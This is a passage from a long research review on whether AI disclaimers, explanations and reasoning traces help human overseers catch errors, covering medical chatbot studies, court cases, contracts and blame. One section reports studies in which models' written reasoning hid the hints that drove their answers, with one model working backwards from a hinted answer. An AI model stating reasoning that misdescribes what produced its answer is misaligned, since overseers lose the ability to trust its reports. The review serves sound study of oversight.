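Chatbots also write disclaimers into their answers. These vary from one answer to the next, so in principle they could act like the mark in the example. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) tested this in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*. They put ten descriptions of eye problems to each chatbot five times and judged which answers could harm a patient. For DeepSeek R1, disclaimers had almost no relationship with harmful answers. ChatGPT-4o's answers were slightly more likely to be dangerous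 when they had no disclaimer. All five of its answers about a scratched cornea were potentially harmful, and none carried a disclaimer. The evidence is limited to ten descriptions and two older models, but treating these disclaimers as a danger signal would not have helped a doctor or patient.

A general notice could still help if it makes people check more carefully, because the checking itself may separate good answers from bad ones. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

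### Experiments on disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. For each of three patients, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

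The trial does not fully support the paper's title. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so changing one's mind was not clearly a mistake, and the trial measured how much students relied on ChatGPT's advice, not whether they caught errors in it. The students also gave that advice unusually little weight to begin with, so a warning could not reduce it much. The estimate is imprecise too, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds that a student changed their mind or more than doubling them.

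*Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on how people perceive AI-written scientific information. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none, but disclaimers describing either the AI's strengths or its limitations made the text seem more credible to readers. Readers may take a list of limitations as candour, in which case a developer could gain trust by admitting faults.

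The best evidence for a general disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from an AI model. The model was wrong about half the time on the logic questions. Under each piece of advice, one group saw a fixed reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink.

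The results for the logic questions can be restated as detection and false rejection rates, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| | Plain advice | Fixed disclaimer | Uncertain words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (detection rate) | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Right advice rejected (false rejection rate) | 34% | 29% | 48% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

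The disclaimer group did better on both measures, which greater wariness alone cannot explain. Highlighting mostly made people reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong. These results count somewhat against the argument that specific signals work better than general ones, but the highlights showed the model's uncertainty about individual words, which is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right.

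I would not put too much weight on the disclaimer's success, however.

Bo and colleagues found no clear benefit from the reminder on the jar questions, and the key result on the logic questions was only just statistically significant (p = .04). Participants saw the reminder just four times in a session of about ten minutes, while an overseer may see such a notice hundreds of times a week. They warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed notice.

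Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they covered. They also criticize most studies for recording whether people followed the AI but not whether they doubted or checked it. One of the more promising results they cite is from Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who told users what kinds of cases a system tended to get wrong. Users then caught more errors in three domains. Such a description, like "less accurate for patients on dialysis", is more specific than a general disclaimer but less specific than a mark on a single answer.

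Confidence labels on single answers have had small effects so far. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The study did not measure checking, so labels might still influence which answers people check. But the same team's interviews revealed a risk, because one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer and so saw no need to check it.

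### The decline of medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
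|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be deadly.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the rate of disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

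Later measurements look very different, largely because researchers count different things. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count that advice as a disclaimer, so both findings can be right. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested newer models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. Results can conflict even for the same model. Sharma and colleagues found almost no disclaimers when late versions of GPT-4o answered questions about images, whereas *Potential and Pitfalls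 of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Advice to see a doctor seems more useful than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor, because it gives the reader something to do. In a study by Reis and colleagues, this advice also became more urgent as the patient's condition did. But the urgency reflects the illness rather than the reliability of the answer, and a chatbot can be wrong about a mild rash and right about a heart attack. Advice to consult a professional also doesn't help a doctor who is overseeing the system.

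### What courts have made of disclaimers

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court counted OpenAI's disclaimers in the company's favour. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost. The judge reasoned that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and partly because ChatGPT had told the journalist it could not open the document. The journalist had not believed the claim. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the output had damaged him.

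Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms in that exchange, so the disclaimers did not work as a contract. They mattered because defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement. The same reasoning helps the developer of a medical system less, because a wrong dose injures a patient whatever the doctor thought of the chatbot's reliability. The developer could still cite its warnings as evidence that it took reasonable care.

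In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), as Blanchard and colleagues recount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its website had told a customer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page of the website gave the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada tried to disown the answer by treating the chatbot as separate from itself, but the tribunal disagreed. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. A similar objection applies to uniform disclaimers, because a general duty to check is little use to someone who cannot tell what needs checking.

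The two decisions are compatible because the journalist had a copy of the lawsuit and good reason to doubt the output, while Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own rules. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and neither involved a professional employed to check the output. Judges who have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations have treated checking them as the lawyer's job.

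### How a contract moves the cost

When a hospital buys an AI system, its contract with the developer can settle who ultimately pays for an error. The patient has not signed the contract and can generally still sue, but the contract affects what the hospital and the developer can recover from each other. Most of that effect comes from four kinds of clause.

A warranty exclusion removes promises about quality. The developer supplies the system "as is", so the hospital cannot easily claim that it paid for an accurate system and did not get one.

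A review clause makes the customer responsible for checking the AI's output. Since at least 2023, OpenAI's *Business terms* have made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the output's accuracy and suitability, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". If the customer is a hospital and one of its doctors misses an error, the developer can argue that the hospital failed to do what it had agreed to do. The doctor has usually not seen the clause.

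A liability cap limits what the developer owes, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, including claims by third parties. A hospital may indemnify the developer against claims arising from the hospital's use of the system, or the developer may indemnify the hospital against claims caused by faults in it.

In an invented example, a hospital pays £100,000 a year for a system. A harmed patient recovers £1 million from the hospital. Without special contract terms, a court would assign 60% of the cost to the developer for a flaw in the system and 40% to the hospital for careless review.

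| Contract terms | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at one year's fees | £100,000 | £900,000 |
| Hospital also indemnifies the developer in full | £0 | £1,000,000 |

This assumes the clauses are enforceable, which varies by country. EU law bars producers from using contracts to avoid liability to people injured by their products. The doctor catches the same number of errors in every row. The clauses might help indirectly, since a hospital that bears the whole cost has more reason to pay for careful review. But they also give the developer less reason to fix the flaw.

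Hospitals do not have to accept such terms. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised them to use their bargaining power to negotiate contracts that limit their liability, and to get the information they need from developers to assess a system's risks. That information could help overseers directly if it reaches them. A small clinic that clicks through standard terms has much less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

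Developers have a reasonable defence of these clauses. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, and the same model may draft both birthday poems and hospital discharge letters. The deployer chooses the task, knows the patients, can test the system on local records and decides how much review each output gets. If developers had to pay for every bad use, they might raise prices for everyone or forbid valuable uses.

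This defence is strongest when the use is unusual or the deployer ignored clear limits, and weaker when the use is common. Knebel and colleagues cite a German survey in which 45% of respondents said they consult generative AI about their symptoms or general health, so a developer can hardly claim that medical questions were unexpected. The defence barely applies to a company that sells a system specifically to recommend insulin doses. Even a deployer who chose the use may be unable to discover a flaw that shows up only across many hospitals, or to fix it once found.

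## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors

An explanation, unlike a uniform disclaimer, changes with each output, so it could show an overseer that a particular recommendation rests on something odd. In most experiments, though, explanations have mainly made people more willing to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. They have helped most when they gave people a quick way to check the answer themselves.

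### How a post-hoc explanation works

Many prediction systems combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow. A feature-based explanation scores each input, or "feature", by how far it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, one of the most common methods, calculates these scores by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes.

Suppose a system estimates the chance that a used car is worth more than $15,000, using only its mileage and model year, and the car is fairly new with low mileage. SHAP compares the estimate with and without each input. Most systems cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cars and averages the resulting estimates.

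| Facts about this car | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Mileage only | 60% |
| Model year only | 70% |
| Both | 90% |

The mileage adds 10 points if it comes first, but 20 points if the model year is already there. SHAP averages the two orders:

mileage = ½ × [(60 − 50) + (90 − 70)] = 15 points

model year = ½ × [(70 − 50) + (90 − 60)] = 25 points

The scores add up to 40 points, the full difference between 50% and 90%. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order, or estimates that average when there are too many orders to compute. Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the system on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The two methods can give different scores for the same output.

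The user typically sees a small chart with "+25" beside the model year and "+15" beside the mileage. The chart does not show that ten of the 40 points arise only because the car is both new and little driven, and divides them between the two bars. It omits crash damage because the system had no data on it. If someone typed 20,000 miles instead of 200,000, the chart still shows points for low mileage. Most importantly, it does not show whether low mileage should add 15 points, so it can describe the system's behaviour accurately even when the estimate is badly wrong.

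### Plausible, faithful and verifiable

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it matches how the system reached its output. It provides verifiability if the overseer can use it to check whether the output is correct. For example, a system might recommend insulin and show the doctor a list of blood-sugar results as its explanation. The list is plausible if the doctor would have picked the same results, and faithful if the system based its recommendation on them. But it does little to help the doctor check the recommendation if the reason not to give insulin is elsewhere in the patient's notes.

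Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Their clearest example is a maze. If a system reports only that the maze has a way out, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the system found the path some other way, so Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to such decisions. But when a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a chart showing that earlier arrests counted most doesn't let the judge check whether the prediction is right.

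Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and classify five as cases where explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were published. Doing better than both people alone and the AI alone is also a stricter standard than catching more errors.

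Faithfulness still matters to some overseers. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a system. A senior radiologist who audits hundreds of decisions does similar work, and would want to know if the system was reacting to a hospital's label on the scans rather than to the lungs. Faithfulness also matters in the mistyped mileage example, because a chart can lead the user to the wrong figure only if it correctly shows that mileage affected the system's output.

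### How reasons persuade

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost the same as with a real reason. But when the person had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, while the real reason still helped. People seem to weigh reasons more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

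In a small 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, people trusted a system that recommended meals about as much when its explanations were empty as when they were real. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research suggesting that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without judging its content.

Early experiments on explainable AI looked encouraging because people made more accurate decisions when they saw explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone would usually have done better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more often.

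Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. More than 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. For both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, though, the explanations improved accuracy on the AI's errors by about 5%, perhaps because most people found those errors easy to spot anyway.

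In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results. If explanations make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, overall accuracy may barely change even though people miss more errors.

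### Trust and responsibility in a car-price experiment

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked at two reasons explanations might lead people to accept wrong advice. Explanations might make the AI seem more competent, or make people feel that the AI is responsible for the result.

Two hundred people each judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with a recommendation from an AI. Of these, 102 also saw SHAP scores for some of each car's features, and 98 did not. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants never learned how well they were doing. After the last car, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far they held it responsible for the outcome.

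The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person. They then used mediation analysis to separate the association between two variables into different routes. Each figure below is the change in that count, in standard deviations, when perceived transparency rises by one standard deviation.

| Route from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice | Effect |
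|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted less wrong advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with adopting more wrong advice. These indirect effects outweighed the direct one, so people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches overall, about a quarter of a switch more over twelve cars.

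Matschak and colleagues found that perceived transparency had a total effect of +0.174 on adopting correct advice, practically identical to its effect on adopting wrong advice. They stress that they found no significant separate routes to adopting correct advice, and they see a paradox in this. A simpler reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

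A mediation analysis can show that data fit a proposed chain of causes, but it can't establish the direction of those causes unless the researchers control each step. Here they randomised only whether people saw explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility by questionnaire at the end, so someone who had deferred to the AI throughout might have rated it competent and responsible to make sense of having deferred. The protective direct effect is also fragile, because it was only just significant (p = .045) and appears only after adjusting for the other two ratings. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent adopted slightly more wrong advice.

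The randomised comparison found weaker effects. Seeing explanations modestly increased perceived transparency (0.192). Its correlation with adopting wrong advice was 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra wrong switches per person, a difference that chance could easily produce in a group of 200. Its correlation with holding the AI responsible was about the same. The study makes it plausible that explanations lead overseers to feel less responsible, but does not establish this. Causation might also run the other way, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may overrely on a system partly to avoid responsibility for a decision.

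### Explanations written by language models

Language models write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

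Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 high-school graduates a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to check alone. Some participants saw the model's full working, known as a reasoning trace, and others saw a summary of it. Two other groups saw arguments that a second model had written after the answer.

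The results of both experiments can be restated as detection and false rejection rates.

| Task | Shown with the answer | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 |
| | Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 |
| | Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
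| | Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.5 |
| | Reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 0.6 |
| | Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 0.3 |
| | Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because the researchers chose facts that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often seemed more believable than its right ones.

In both experiments, people accepted more answers when the explanation only supported the answer. They caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct answers, and d′ (how well they told correct answers from wrong ones) rose slightly. That might suit someone choosing a restaurant, but it is bad for an overseer whose main job is to stop harmful mistakes. Sources alone did better on both measures.

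In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace were as accurate overall as people who saw arguments for and against, at 60.4%. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those arguments did produce the highest detection rate, but with 25 people in each group, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

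### Whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, can misdescribe what produced a model's answer, even though it comes before the answer and so is not strictly a post-hoc explanation. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

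According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may differ. In one case, the hint gave 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem, and analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would lead to it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar findings from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the fabrication was visible in the internal analysis but not in the text.

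Not all stated reasoning is this unreliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't get the answer without it, but can be "performative" when the model already has one. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning. If reasoning is more faithful when it is necessary, it may be least informative on easy, routine cases, which make up much of what many overseers see.

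How much this matters for catching errors depends on whether the overseer can check the steps. An overseer can catch a mistake in visible arithmetic regardless of how the model produced it. But if a referral letter suggests that a patient has strained a muscle, the model may adopt that diagnosis and write a convincing case for it from the symptoms. The doctor may then take the output as an independent second opinion, even though the diagnosis came from the letter. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of the original traces, which creates more opportunities for omissions.

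### Babic and Cohen on blame

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability as now practised often cannot support blame. To blame someone, we usually need to know why they acted. A driver who speeds to get an injured child to hospital deserves a different judgement from one who speeds for fun. Babic and Cohen think post-hoc explanations can't supply such reasons, because several explanations can fit the same output, and one constructed afterwards may miss what actually produced it. They call the algorithms that generate these explanations "insincere-by-design".

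The argument is about blame for the automated decision itself, but it also has a consequence for overseers. If an explanation misdescribed the grounds for a recommendation, nobody can fairly say that the doctor saw those grounds on the screen.

One reply is that software has no intentions to judge, so nobody needs a sincere account of its reasons. Courts decide whether a developer or doctor was careless by looking at what that person knew and did. A reconstruction made afterwards can be good evidence of what they knew and did, as it is when engineers investigate a plane crash.

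An explanation produced after a decision can still be true. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". Anyone with access to the system can test that claim by running the application again with the higher income. They can also test whether changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision. Babic and Cohen's point about uniqueness still applies, because a smaller debt might also have secured the loan, and the lender can choose which fact to report. These replies make a good case for explanations as evidence for investigators who can run tests, but a weaker case for showing them to a doctor who has only a fixed panel and a minute to read it.

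Babic and Cohen's alternative is interpretable AI, meaning models simple enough for people to read directly, such as short decision trees. They accept that these models are sometimes less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that the loss of accuracy is often exaggerated.

However, Fok and Weld report that interpretable models have not led to significantly better human decisions than post-hoc explanations. Interpretable models may make blame fairer without helping overseers catch more errors. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied models that first identify concepts a person can recognise and then use those concepts to make a prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the models' mistakes about concepts also seemed to lead users to reject correct predictions. Letting users correct the concepts appeared to reduce this problem.

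### When explanations have raised detection

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to pick the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

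The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in the largest mazes. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation helps if checking it is much easier than doing the task and the person has a reason to care about the result.

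In one variation, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed the AI's wrong answers. But a system that could mark its own illegal moves would not need a person to catch them. Every wrong path in these mazes also had a visible flaw, while real explanations of wrong answers can be smooth and consistent.

Written explanations have helped people catch AI errors when they could compare the explanation with the question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, 40% of which were wrong. Students who saw only the answer replaced a wrong one with the right one 27.5% of the time. With the model's explanation, they did so 47.5% of the time, which still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. They also accepted 89% of its correct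 answers, up from 63%, so greater wariness cannot account for the improvement.

This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' results on LSAT questions. One possible reason is that Bansal's team wrote the arguments for the wrong options, while ChatGPT-5 generated the explanations for its own wrong answers, and those explanations may have contained more clues to the errors. The newer study also had only 20 students per group.

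Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one study, 27 students solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation barely changed their accuracy (49%) but made them more confident. The results may differ from those for verbal questions because a verbal argument is easier to check against a verbal question than against shapes, although the studies also used different models.

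Some of the errors in the factual-question experiment were visible in the explanation. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. When explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, people answered correctly 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the explanations were consistent. People who opened a source also detected errors more often, 37% of the time compared with 24% for people who had links but did not open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful already, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

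Designers can also make people think before they see an explanation, such as by adding a short wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people less likely to accept correct advice. People did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. Preference and performance again differed. Participants preferred reasoning that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. A hospital that let its doctors vote on an explanation format could easily end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

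## Who gets blamed after an AI-assisted error

An explanation that leaves the detection rate unchanged may still affect whom people blame afterwards. Supporters of explainable AI usually expect explanations to help investigators trace a harmful decision back to the people behind the system. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argued that post-hoc explanations could make this harder. Later experiments give little support to their main psychological claim, but other factors strongly affect blame, such as when a radiologist first looked at a scan.

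### How explanations might misdirect blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations may increase the blame people place on an AI system, though they accept that people blame unexplained systems too. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on. A bank's system that gives applicants reasons for refusing them seems to have acted on those reasons, so people may judge it as they would judge a loan officer. Lima and colleagues add that people may blame software even without crediting it with intentions. On a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people also blame whoever could have prevented the harm. Explanations can make a system seem more capable than it is, so people may think it could have done so.

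The next premise is that observers may hold the people a system makes decisions about partly responsible for the outcome. A counterfactual explanation, such as the one about a loan applicant's income, makes the applicant seem to control the decision. Lima and colleagues think this control is mostly an illusion, since an applicant who hears that they lacked collateral usually can't do much about it.

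Developers choose what the explanations contain, so a developer who wants to avoid blame can emphasize the system's or the applicant's part in a decision. Lima and colleagues connect this to agency laundering. They add that blame can be misplaced without anyone intending it, and that developers do not always deserve all of it.

Lima and colleagues argue that public opinion matters even though courts could ignore it, because it influences regulation and because liability rules people find unfair could deter them from using useful systems. They say little about overseers, except that a system's user "may also absorb responsibility from designers" because the user is closest to the harmful decision.

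### Whether people blame software that explains itself

A year later, three of the same researchers tested the first premise in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read that a technology firm's AI system had rejected Taylor, a junior software developer. The system either gave no explanation, cited Taylor's lack of experience, or cited the fact that she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

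The second study (406 people) used a hospital scenario in which an AI system classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. She waited eight hours and then, depending on the version, either got medication or died. The third (538 people) added cases of kidney failure and explanations based on race, a factor doctors have used in decisions about kidney disease.

Compared with no explanation, the neutral explanation did not clearly change how much anyone was blamed. The discriminatory explanation clearly changed blame, but mostly for the humans. The table shows the approximate share of the variation in blame that the type of explanation accounted for.

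| Study | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer | Blame of the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1% (not significant) | 17% | 8% |
| Hospital | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Hospital, with race added | 0% (not significant) | 7% | 1% |

This counts against the first premise. When the software's stated reason was outrageous, participants focused on the people responsible, much as supporters of explainable AI would hope. How much participants blamed the AI depended far more on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who rejected the idea barely blamed the AI, while those who accepted it blamed the AI about as much as the humans.

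Each explanation was a single sentence, though, and a more elaborate one might make software seem more like an agent. The stories also included no individual overseer, because the "user" was always a firm or a hospital.

The results do suggest a modified version of the third premise. Adding a harmless explanation did not reduce the blame placed on a developer, but showing a discriminatory one increased it considerably. A developer worried about blame therefore has reason to avoid showing damaging explanations, which are the ones an overseer most needs to see.

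### Poisonous mushrooms

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), by Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, reports two experiments in which the participants were overseers themselves. In the first, 410 people looked at 15 photographs of mushrooms and decided which to pick, with advice from an app. About half saw only the app's classification. The others also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had mattered most to the classification, and similar images from the app's training data. Everyone then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a poisonous mushroom.

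People who had seen explanations blamed the AI less than people who had not (3.72 compared with 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, p = .012). They did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53 compared with 5.34). This is the reverse of what the first premise predicts. One possible reason is that an explanation can show signs of a mistake, which makes it harder for a user to blame only the app.

The follow-up, with 501 people, did not replicate the effect. It tested three kinds of explanation separately, including the heat map and the similar images. Average blame of the AI was 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one, and none of the differences was significant. All three differences were in the same direction as in the first study but less than half as large. Mara and colleagues suggest that some kinds of explanation may reveal errors better than others. It is at least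 as likely that the results differed by chance, since the original effect was small. The safest conclusion from both papers is that explaining a system's output has little effect on how much people blame the system.

In the follow-up, participants blamed the AI (4.63) about as much as themselves (4.74), yet they rated its free will, intentions and mind of its own below 2 on a five-point scale. These ratings barely correlated with how much they blamed the AI. People can apparently blame a system without thinking that it acts for reasons, which weakens the part of the argument that relies on Scanlon. The part about capability has slightly more support, because many participants explained their blame ratings by what each party could or should have done. One wrote that the app should have considered more features of the mushroom.

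How much participants blamed the AI was also unrelated to how much they blamed themselves (r = .01). If they had used the app as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. Participants who blamed the AI more did tend to blame its developers more (r = .63).

These judgements are about an imagined accident. In Matschak and colleagues' car-price experiment, people made actual decisions, and those who found the AI more transparent also held it more responsible, though this was only a correlation.

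### Who seems to have been in control

None of these experiments directly tested the second premise, that explanations make decision subjects look responsible. A direct test would compare how much observers blame rejected applicants who did and did not receive a counterfactual explanation.

In the mushroom follow-up, participants blamed themselves more if they thought they could have spotted the wrong classification, but the correlation was weak (r = .17), accounting for about 3% of the variation in self-blame. If explanations gave people a strong sense that they could have caught the error, self-blame should have risen in the groups that saw them. It rose slightly in all three of these groups, most with the similar images (from 4.61 to 4.95), but not significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

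Participants blamed the poisoned friend the least, but still rated his blame at 3.70 out of 7. In this version of the story he was a mushroom enthusiast, and one participant reasoned that he should have checked what he was eating. People may well blame a victim who seems to have known enough to avoid the harm. It is still unknown whether an explanation on a screen creates the same impression.

### The missed brain bleed

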